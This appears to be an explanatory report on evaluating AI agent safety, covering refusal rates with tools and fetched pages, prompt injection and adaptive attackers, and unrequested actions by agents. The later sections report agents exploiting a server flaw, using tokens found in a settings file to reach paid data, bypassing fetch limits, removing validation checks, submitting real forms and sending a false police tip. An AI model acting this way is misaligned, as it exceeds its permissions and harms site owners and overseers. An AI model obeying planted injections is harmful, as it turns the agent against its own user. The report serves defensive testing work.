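| No page | The user makes the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Page pasted in | The prompt contains the page's text and the request | 2.47 |
| Page fetched by tool | The user gives a web address and the request together, and the model fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |
| Fetching separated | The user first asks only for the page, then makes the request in the next message | 2.44 |

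The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched one. Pasting in the page, which requires no tool, accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86 points between the lowest and highest average scores, so letting users attach documents to an ordinary chat should have much of the same effect.

The remaining difference seems to depend on timing. Separating the fetch from the harmful request lowered the score in seven of the eight models, although the tool and the page were the same. One possible reason is that a second message gives the model an extra chance to refuse. Nawal and colleagues checked this by putting an unrelated harmless exchange before the ordinary combined request, which produced only about a third of the reduction. When they kept two messages but asked for the page and the harmful answer together, the scores went back up. They borrow a term from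 human psychology, commitment bias, to describe this pattern, in which a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse the rest of it. The experiment shows that the order of events matters, but not what happens inside the model.

Separating the steps only partly solved the problem, since all eight models still scored higher than with no page. The subject of the page mattered more. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the relevant pages with unrelated ones, the average score for fetched pages fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Fetching a page, or including the phrase "based on the content" in the prompt, is therefore not enough to make a model comply.

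### Pages that warn against the act

A page about the dangers of an act can make a model less careful. Nawal and colleagues sorted their pages into five levels, from those that opposed the harmful act to those that directly enabled it. Enabling pages produced the highest average score, 2.91. The pages most opposed to the act, which included safety warnings and counterarguments, still averaged 2.25, or 25% more than the average of 1.80 with no page.

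That percentage depends on where the scale starts. The same change would be a 56% increase on a scale from 0 to 4, so the 0.45-point difference is the better figure to remember. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

In one case, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page for fire wardens about evacuation and reporting incidents. The page contained nothing that would help someone compose a threat. Nawal and colleagues often found that the harmful details in such answers were not on the page, and they suspect that reading about a subject prompts the model to draw on related knowledge it already has. Masking the page's specialised keywords restored refusals even though the page still argued against the act, which supports this explanation. The pages at different levels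 also differed in length, source and other ways, so their stance may not explain all the variation between levels.

If this explanation is right, blocking dangerous websites will not solve the problem, because the dangerous material comes from the model. A filter that examined only page text flagged 18.8% of the opposing pages and 39.4% of the enabling ones. Stricter filtering would also remove pages that people need for legitimate work, since relevance makes a search result useful.

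### Tools that are merely available

A model may refuse fewer requests even before it has fetched anything. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks paired with the software functions an agent would need to carry them out. In plain conversation, the models refused 92% of the requests on average. Instructions that encouraged tool use, without any actual tools, made no consistent difference.

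Refusals fell to 69% when the researchers added descriptions of the tools but told the model to reply in ordinary prose, and to 53% when they told it to call the tool. The drop varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B went from 94% in conversation to 10%, while Gemma 4 12B went from 94% to 78%, so a chat test would not have helped a developer choose between them.

In the middle condition, the system prompt still contained an instruction to emit tool calls, which conflicted with the request for prose. Without that instruction, the models refused 77% of requests, still well below the rate in conversation. Another model judged the conversational answers, while the researchers scored the conditions with tools by looking for calls to the harmful functions. This difference in scoring could explain part of the gap between conversation and the conditions with tools, but not the drop between the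 two kinds of tool condition.

Rodríguez and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity to find out whether tools stopped the models from recognising harm. A pattern that distinguished harmful from harmless requests in conversation still did so reasonably well when tools were present. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the models refused it. The difference in refusals was greatest among the requests that registered as least harmful, which suggests that a test made up only of flagrant requests would miss much of the change.

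Gupta, Saha and colleagues looked for a similar internal signal of refusal. In four of their five models the signal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of those calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The signal may therefore be more useful for monitoring than for control.

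### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's written answer and its tool calls can contradict each other. According to *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that a group of open models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Anyone who read only the text would have counted these turns as safe.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same contradiction in six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also queried clinical records and exported a document. Most of the requests used jailbreak framings, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens when nobody is trying to get around a refusal. The written refusals that were scored came after all the tool calls had finished, so some models may have looked at the data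 and then declined to share it, which is less serious than sending it to someone.

The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden call in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 73% with added safety instructions and 16% with instructions to use tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 80%, 95% and 74% of runs, respectively. It did better mainly because it made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs. When it did use tools, it made forbidden calls about as often as the other models.

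Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested models with plain requests as well as jailbreaks. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and in versions with tools, and set fixed rules for what counted as an unsafe call, such as changing a student's grade without authorisation. Of the plain requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Safety instructions reduced the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

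These figures show that a refusal in chat does not guarantee a refusal of the matching tool request, but not that tools made every model more harmful overall. Suppose a model refuses at random three times out of four, with or without tools. It would then accept a quarter of the tool requests whose chat versions it had refused, even though the tools had changed nothing. In three of the five models, unsafe tool calls were less common than non-refusals in chat. Mistral 7B, for example, failed to refuse 56% of the chat requests but made unsafe calls on only 35% of the matching tool requests. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do anything harmful. The wording also differed, because only the tool requests named specific tools.

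### Larger and newer models

The most dramatic results come from small open models, which developers often train less thoroughly to refuse. Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of AgentREVEAL on six closed models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the scores of all six. The increase was only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, which already refused nearly everything, but 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than the average for the open models. Separating the fetch from the request helped five of the six models and made the sixth, DeepSeek-V3, worse.

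In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models with and without tools. The models all accept images as well as text, and they include several of the leading models from the first half of 2026. Each request combined a picture with a question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket at work and a question about how to do the same. The tools could only zoom in, read text, label objects or run code on the picture. All eleven models refused less often with tools on all three test sets, by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

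| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

These increases are consistent, though much smaller than those in the studies of small models. An increase also occurred with software the researchers did not build. Google's Agentic Vision, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools, failed to refuse 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

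To test whether the tools' output mattered, Takehi and colleagues gave the models a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged. The failure rates with the real and fake tools were almost the same, at about 34%. Irrelevant pages had no effect in AgentREVEAL, but the unchanged picture was relevant to the harmful request. Both results fit the idea that models refuse less when they have more on-topic material to work through.

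Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results. They report that failures became more common as the number of tool calls increased, but this is weak evidence because the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is about to refuse doesn't need to zoom in first. In a better test, they inserted the original request and picture again just before the final answer. This lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average and made every model safer, which suggests that the position of the request explains some of the problem. It is also an easy change for developers to make.

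### Scientific agents and their base models

Specialised agents add instructions, databases and software for a particular field to a general model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared five such agents for chemistry and biology with the underlying models alone. The researchers used four GPT models and 50 requests that asked for a chemical to be made more harmful, for example by increasing its toxicity. Each system had three tries at every request, and the researchers counted a request as successful if any of the three answers was harmful.

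Without a wrapper, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of direct requests. The rate rose to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. A fourth wrapper, STELLA, left the rate at 2% while raising the model's score on a difficult science test from 62% to 76%, so a wrapper can improve a model's scientific performance without making it refuse fewer harmful requests. Across all 20 pairings of wrapper and model, the rate rose in ten, stayed the same in six and fell in four. Many of the changes were tiny, since one request in 50 changes the rate by two percentage points. No wrapper raised the rate on direct requests for GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models.

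To simulate a determined user, Lee and colleagues also used an automated attack that keeps rewording a request based on the model's answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests with bare GPT-6-Luna, but on 8% to 30% when the model ran inside the wrappers. For GPT-5.5, success rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. A wrapped model can therefore do well in a propensity test with plain requests and still have much weaker safeguards than the bare model.

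The tools may not be the main cause. When Lee and colleagues switched off Biomni's tools, the attack's success rate went from 56% to 60% with GPT-5.5 and from 28% to 22% with GPT-6-Luna. Both rates were still far above the 2% for either bare model. Biomni's instructions, its repeated calls to the model or the way it divides up the work could be responsible. A developer who retests only after adding a tool might miss an equally large effect from a rewritten system prompt.

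It is also unclear how dangerous the answers were. DrugAgent produced the most harmful answers with GPT-5.2, yet it cut the model's score on the science test from 62% to 28%. GPT-5.5 judged whether answers were harmful, and no chemist checked that the suggested modifications would work. Most of the other studies also used models as judges. Takehi and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 97 of 100 answers, which suggests that it can recognise refusals. But recognising a correct recipe takes expertise that the judges and most human checkers may lack.

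### What a refusal test needs to include

Like other propensity tests, a refusal test should run on the product as customers get it. It should also run on the bare model in chat, so that the developer can tell whether a failure came from the model or from what was built around it. The requests should be worded the same in both tests where possible. The developer can then add the instructions, the visible tools and the retrieved pages one at a time, as Rodríguez and colleagues did with tool descriptions, to see which lowers the refusal rate.

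Testers also need to record tool calls separately from written answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a follow-up to AgentREVEAL, measured how often ten models fetched a page in response to a harmful request. The models did so 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% on average in six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched a page 21.3% of the time in English and 77.4% in Igbo. Fetching a page is usually harmless in itself, and the model may still refuse afterwards, but the decision to call a tool would matter far more if the tool sent money. A product used in several languages needs refusal tests in each of them.

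A low rate of harmful results can also mean that the agent is incompetent. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that deals with this by pairing 250 harmful web tasks with 250 similar safe ones. A harmful task might be to send a shop owner a blackmail message through the contact form, and its safe partner to send a thank-you note the same way. The agents worked on copies of four kinds of website, including a forum and an online shop. Tur and colleagues sorted the outcomes of the harmful tasks into immediate refusal, refusal after starting, a failed attempt and completion.

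The tested models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show why the four outcomes matter. Qwen-2-VL 72B refused only 0.7% of the harmful tasks, completed about a quarter, and tried but failed at nearly all the rest. A more skilled model with the same tendencies would have done far more damage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64%, but in the hand-checked part of the test, most of its refusals came after it had begun the task. A late refusal may be harmless if the agent has only opened a page, but it is too late if the agent has already posted a harmful message.

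Safe tasks also show whether a model got a good score by refusing to use its tools at all. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gave 30 models 11 harmful requests, paired with legitimate tasks that used the same operations. The models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. In pairs where a model had shown it could do the legitimate task, it carried out the harmful one 9.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate trials and carried out none of the paired harmful requests. An agent can therefore be both useful and safe on simple tasks like these, but 11 requests are too few to establish that it would be safe in a real product.

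## Attacks hidden in the pages and files a model reads

Ordinary people wrote the web pages used in the refusal experiments, with no model in mind. But anyone can publish a page or send an email, so a model may also read text from people who want to misuse it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read, hoping it will follow them against the user's interests. Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the model to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing whose they are.

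Models are vulnerable to planted instructions because instructions and data reach them in the same form. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything a model reads ends up in one sequence of text, and that models can't reliably tell which parts came from whom. Willison had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from an outsider as a command. An injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. The planted instruction may also be harmless in itself, such as a request to forward an email, so a model that reliably refuses its own user's harmful requests may still obey it.

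Giving a model a browser, a mailbox or access to files exposes it to text from strangers, whose instructions it might follow. It doesn't face this risk when it reads only what its developer and user write. Even in a plain chat window, a user may paste in a document that contains hidden instructions, but a model without tools can then do little beyond giving a bad answer.

Attackers already plant such instructions on live websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 1.09 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Three AI models judged each page, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages that most of the votes classed as real attempts to redirect an agent. This figure does not measure how common the attacks are on the web as a whole, because the pages were all suspicious to begin with.

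### The three conditions for data theft

In June 2025, Willison proposed that an injection can steal a user's data when the agent has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The browser agent with a mailbox has all three, because it can search old messages, read strangers' emails and send new ones.

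Willison points out that an agent can leak data without an email tool, by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. A single tool can also be enough to meet the conditions. A connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read bug reports from the public, open private code and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Because the third property includes making changes, the rule also covers attacks that delete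 the user's files without sending anything out.

Removing any one property changes what testers need to find out. The methods in the middle column of the table below come from Meta's examples, and the tests follow from those methods.

| Property removed | How a developer might remove it | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads email only from trusted senders | Whether strangers' text still gets in, for example inside a message that a friend forwards |
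| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent browses in a sandbox with no saved logins | Whether the sandbox really contains no private data, and what harm the agent could do without any |
| Changes and outside communication | A person approves every message before the agent sends it | Whether data can leave by another route, and whether people read what they approve |

When all three properties are present, testers have to measure how often the model obeys an attacker. Removing one often makes testing easier, because testers mostly have to check that the restriction works. For example, if the email service itself rejects mail from strangers, it matters much less whether the model would obey such mail. An agent's properties may also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that first searches the web and then gains access to internal systems, with outside communication permanently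 switched off. Hostile text from the first stage may still be in the model's input during the second, so a test that starts in the second stage would miss it.

Neither rule covers every injection. Meta explicitly leaves out misinformation in an agent's answers, which an attacker can cause even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send it out. Chen and colleagues attacked agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 and succeeded on 40.6% of the tasks where the goal was to alter the agent's answer, compared with 7.9% of the tasks where the goal was to make the agent change something. So an agent that can only read and answer still needs injection tests if people will act on its answers.

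### How an injection test works

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which an agent works on a legitimate task from the user while the material it reads contains a malicious task planted by an attacker. The tester checks whether the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. CAISI added malicious tasks with more serious consequences, such as running an unknown program, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried them out.

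An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as success. Across five of CAISI's malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, because a low rate on a very damaging task may matter more than a high rate on a trivial one.

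Testers also have to decide how far an attack must get to count as successful. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. Some tests are stricter and require the agent to complete both the attacker's task and the user's, which *SIR* (2026) calls joint success. Such attacks are especially worrying because the user gets the expected result and has less reason to check what else happened.

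A failed attack shows that an agent resisted only if the agent encountered the attack. Anthropic's latest browser test therefore uses only environments in which the model always encounters it. Testers also need clean copies of the same pages, for the same reason that refusal tests need safe tasks. Chen and colleagues paired every attacked page with a clean one. GPT-6 Astra identified the attacked pages better than any other general-purpose model in the comparison, but it also flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages.

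A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out user tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. Testing whether a model can spot injections is therefore no substitute for running the agent on a task.

### Attackers who adapt

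A fixed collection of attacks loses its value as developers train their models to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored near the top. A high score on such a test may show only that the attacks are familiar. In CAISI's early work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for example, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A new attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

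Chen and colleagues automated this kind of adaptation. Their program places an instruction on a page, runs the agent in a sandbox and checks whether the attacker's goal was met. If the attack failed, one model analyzes why and another rewrites the instruction, changing its wording, format or position. The program then resets the sandbox and tries again, up to 64 attempts in all. Before adaptation, the attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. After adaptation, they succeeded on 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% for the other five agents.

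An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic ran two versions of an automated attacker on Claude Fable 5.1 in the same 40 coding scenarios. When the model had no injection safeguards, the first version succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, and the second, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.9%.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer who tests a new model only with attacks collected from weak models may therefore underestimate how easily it can be hijacked.

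### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, all of them fail about 37% of the time, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. The same calculation applies to many victims. If an email hijacks one agent in a thousand and the attacker sends it to a thousand inboxes, there is again a 63% chance that it catches at least one. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, accordingly treats persistence and scale as the core of the threat, more than success on a single try.

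Repeating an attack often helps less than the formula predicts, as in the hacking exercises with deep research. When CAISI repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%, because some attacks rarely worked.

The formula can also give a figure that is too low, because attackers learn from their failures. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks with GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on 27% of tasks, but the adapted attacks succeeded on 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the formula's figure was too high. The original rate of 2.05% would imply 73%, but the researchers measured 31%. Testers therefore need to measure the success rate over 64 attempts directly instead of calculating it from the rate for one attempt.

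Repeated attempts can also get past filters that catch most attacks. Anthropic's injection probes check the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Against the stronger coding attacker, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. This supports Willison's view that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Anthropic responds that real attackers rarely know the exact set-up they face, and that each further attempt gives defenders another chance to notice them.

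### Testing the whole product

In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product had a browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown software flaws that CAISI found. In certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session, and then impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

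CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because the product's other security measures would block them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack that got past several of the product's AI-based protections. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

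A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and an ordinary security review might have dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. Testers therefore need to attack the whole product, including its browser, logins, filters and connections to other services, and they need expertise in both conventional hacking and language models. The 50% figure describes one attack chain that specialists built, not how often ordinary attacks would have succeeded.

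Safeguards can also interact in ways that only a test of the whole product will reveal. To prevent misuse, Fable 5.1 has a filter for cyberattack material. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. All the successful hijackings were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might also have failed on some of the blocked requests, since those were the ones that looked most like cyberattacks.

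### Attack success rates in 2026

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with and without safeguards, according to Anthropic's September 2026 figures. The models used extended reasoning. The browser test had 110 scenarios with 10 attempts at each, and the computer-use test, in which the agent operates a graphical interface, had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each.

| Test | Model | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
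|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Browser | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% |

In the browser test, the safeguards combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The zeros are encouraging but weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or these safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

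The computer-use attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts, even though it had trained on the test scenarios. Earlier models did much worse in graphical interfaces. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt to hijack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 17.8% chance of success. By the 200th attempt, the chance had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

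Other tests also found low attack success rates for new models. In *ANGLER*, attacks planted in web pages succeeded at most 0.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding and other tools as well as computer use, OpenAI reported an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. The chance was 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 1% for Fable 5.1 on nearly the same attacks, without its injection-specific safeguards. Testing without those safeguards should have put Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage, so it is probably more resistant than GPT-6 Astra to these attacks.

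Few comparisons between published rates are that close, and even versions of the same benchmark can differ. The Decoder reported in July that attackers given 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark had a 2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5. In September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, the figure was 4.8%.

Differences between separate test suites can be far larger. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5's attack success rate was 0.28% in Anthropic's browser test and 30.7% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Anthropic reported the share of attempts that succeeded, while Chen and colleagues reported the share of tasks in which any of up to 64 attempts succeeded. Counted by scenario, Anthropic's result is 2 out of 110, or 1.8%. Chen and colleagues also included attacks that only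 altered the agent's answer, and without those their figure falls to 7.9%. Their attacker rewrote its instructions in response to Sonnet 5's behaviour, while Anthropic reused attacks made for another model. The two agents also ran in different software. A developer choosing between models would learn more by running the same adaptive attacker against each one in its own product.

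## Harm from actions nobody asked for

An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it and its user asks for something harmless. Suppose a user asks the browser agent to tidy the mailbox, and it deletes a year of receipts. This kind of harm depends mostly on write access, the ability to change something outside the system. An agent with only read access, which lets it fetch information, can give a wrong answer, but the user has a chance to notice the error before acting on it. With write access, the agent can submit a form, delete a file, buy a ticket or publish a post before anyone has seen what it is about to do.

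A tool labelled read-only can sometimes still change things. Some mailing lists remove a subscriber as soon as somebody opens a particular web address, so an agent that can only open pages could unsubscribe someone. Testers need to check what a tool can do in practice and not rely on its label.

### Mistakes, overreach and circumvention

Some unrequested actions happen because an agent misinterprets an instruction or wrongly predicts what an action will do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, because it interpreted the instruction as also covering monitoring notifications.

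In other cases the agent goes further than its task requires, although no rule explicitly forbids the extra step. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions rare instances in which the model sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks.

Deliberate circumvention is more worrying, because the agent runs into a restriction and looks for a way around it. OpenAI uses auditor agents to search for ways a model might misbehave. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and removed validation checks that blocked their progress.

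In all these cases the agent was still working on its assigned task. Anthropic has also studied simulated deployments in which models acted against their instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model, and this behaviour needs separate tests.

A mistake can be hard to tell from a circumvention because a deleted file looks the same either way, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence. After reviewing the cyber-test incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. A better method is to rerun the model from some point in the record and change the evidence it sees. If a clearer prohibition stops the action, the agent had probably misunderstood its limits, but if the action continues, better-worded instructions are unlikely to be enough.

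The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A user can restore a message from the trash folder but cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. Many actions are reversible only for a while, because trash folders empty automatically and people act on false information. An error that is easy to undo on the first day may be permanent by the time somebody notices it.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

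Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions that Claude models took on real websites without any attacker involved. Anthropic groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
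- using URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

In the most technical case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool failed with an error message. The model found a script on the server that returned any file it requested, read the script's code, and found a flaw that let it run commands. It then used the university's server to finish the calculation. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to query data otherwise available only for a fee.

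An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. In a different test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Haiku's behavior looks like a mistake, but the research model's is harder to classify because it may have treated the real form as an acceptable substitute.

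Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It had been assigned example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the false tip was an overreach that a rule against submitting forms might have prevented.

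Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the summer's cyber-test incidents. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police department more than a week later, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". The impact was small partly because the department's spam filter had kept the tip from investigators.

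The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website, and that nobody processed them (quoted in Willison, 2026). PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026. If the earlier date is right, they went undisclosed for more than a year. A White House task force called the incidents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, a much harsher description than Anthropic's.

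Training may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task. If the score depends only on the finished result, a model gets full marks for working around a broken tool and none for stopping to report the fault. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has not shown that it accounts for the October cases. Anthropic also investigated the biased reasoning behind the most serious summer incident and found no single root cause in training, though adding alignment exercises to the training reduced the problem.

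### Tests for unrequested actions

Search Engine Journal notes that many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Ordinary benchmarks mostly avoid such tasks because a question with no answer is useless for measuring ability, but a test of unrequested action needs them. A tester might ask an agent to download a report from a page that no longer works, and leave an administrator's password in a nearby file. The agent should tell the user that the report is unavailable. After the summer incidents, Anthropic added a hacking exercise that has no solution inside the permitted scope and gives mixed signals about whether its surroundings are real, a combination it had never tested before.

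The agent also needs a way to give up during a test. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether an agent that keeps going is refusing to stop or has no way to. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to leave an impossible exercise, could not, and then attacked a real machine.

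Other tasks should be possible to complete within the rules but have a tempting forbidden shortcut. For example, the agent could request data through a slow approval process or take it immediately with a token it finds on the page. As with the paired tasks in refusal tests, testers should also run a version that permits the shortcut, to check that the agent can use it.

Instructions to stop before the last step need their own tests, since Haiku 4.5 failed to follow one. The tester can vary how many confirmation pages follow the form, including none, and check whether the server received anything. An agent that has learned to expect a final "Are you sure?" will submit the form by mistake when there isn't one.

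The best way to test how a model handles unclear permission is to give it several versions of one task, each with clearer evidence of a limit on what it may do. Anthropic did something similar by editing the records of the summer incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Claude Mythos 5 refrained only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In ordinary work the best response is often to ask, so the test needs a simulated user who can answer. It should also include tasks where permission is obvious, because otherwise an agent that asks before every action would get a perfect score.

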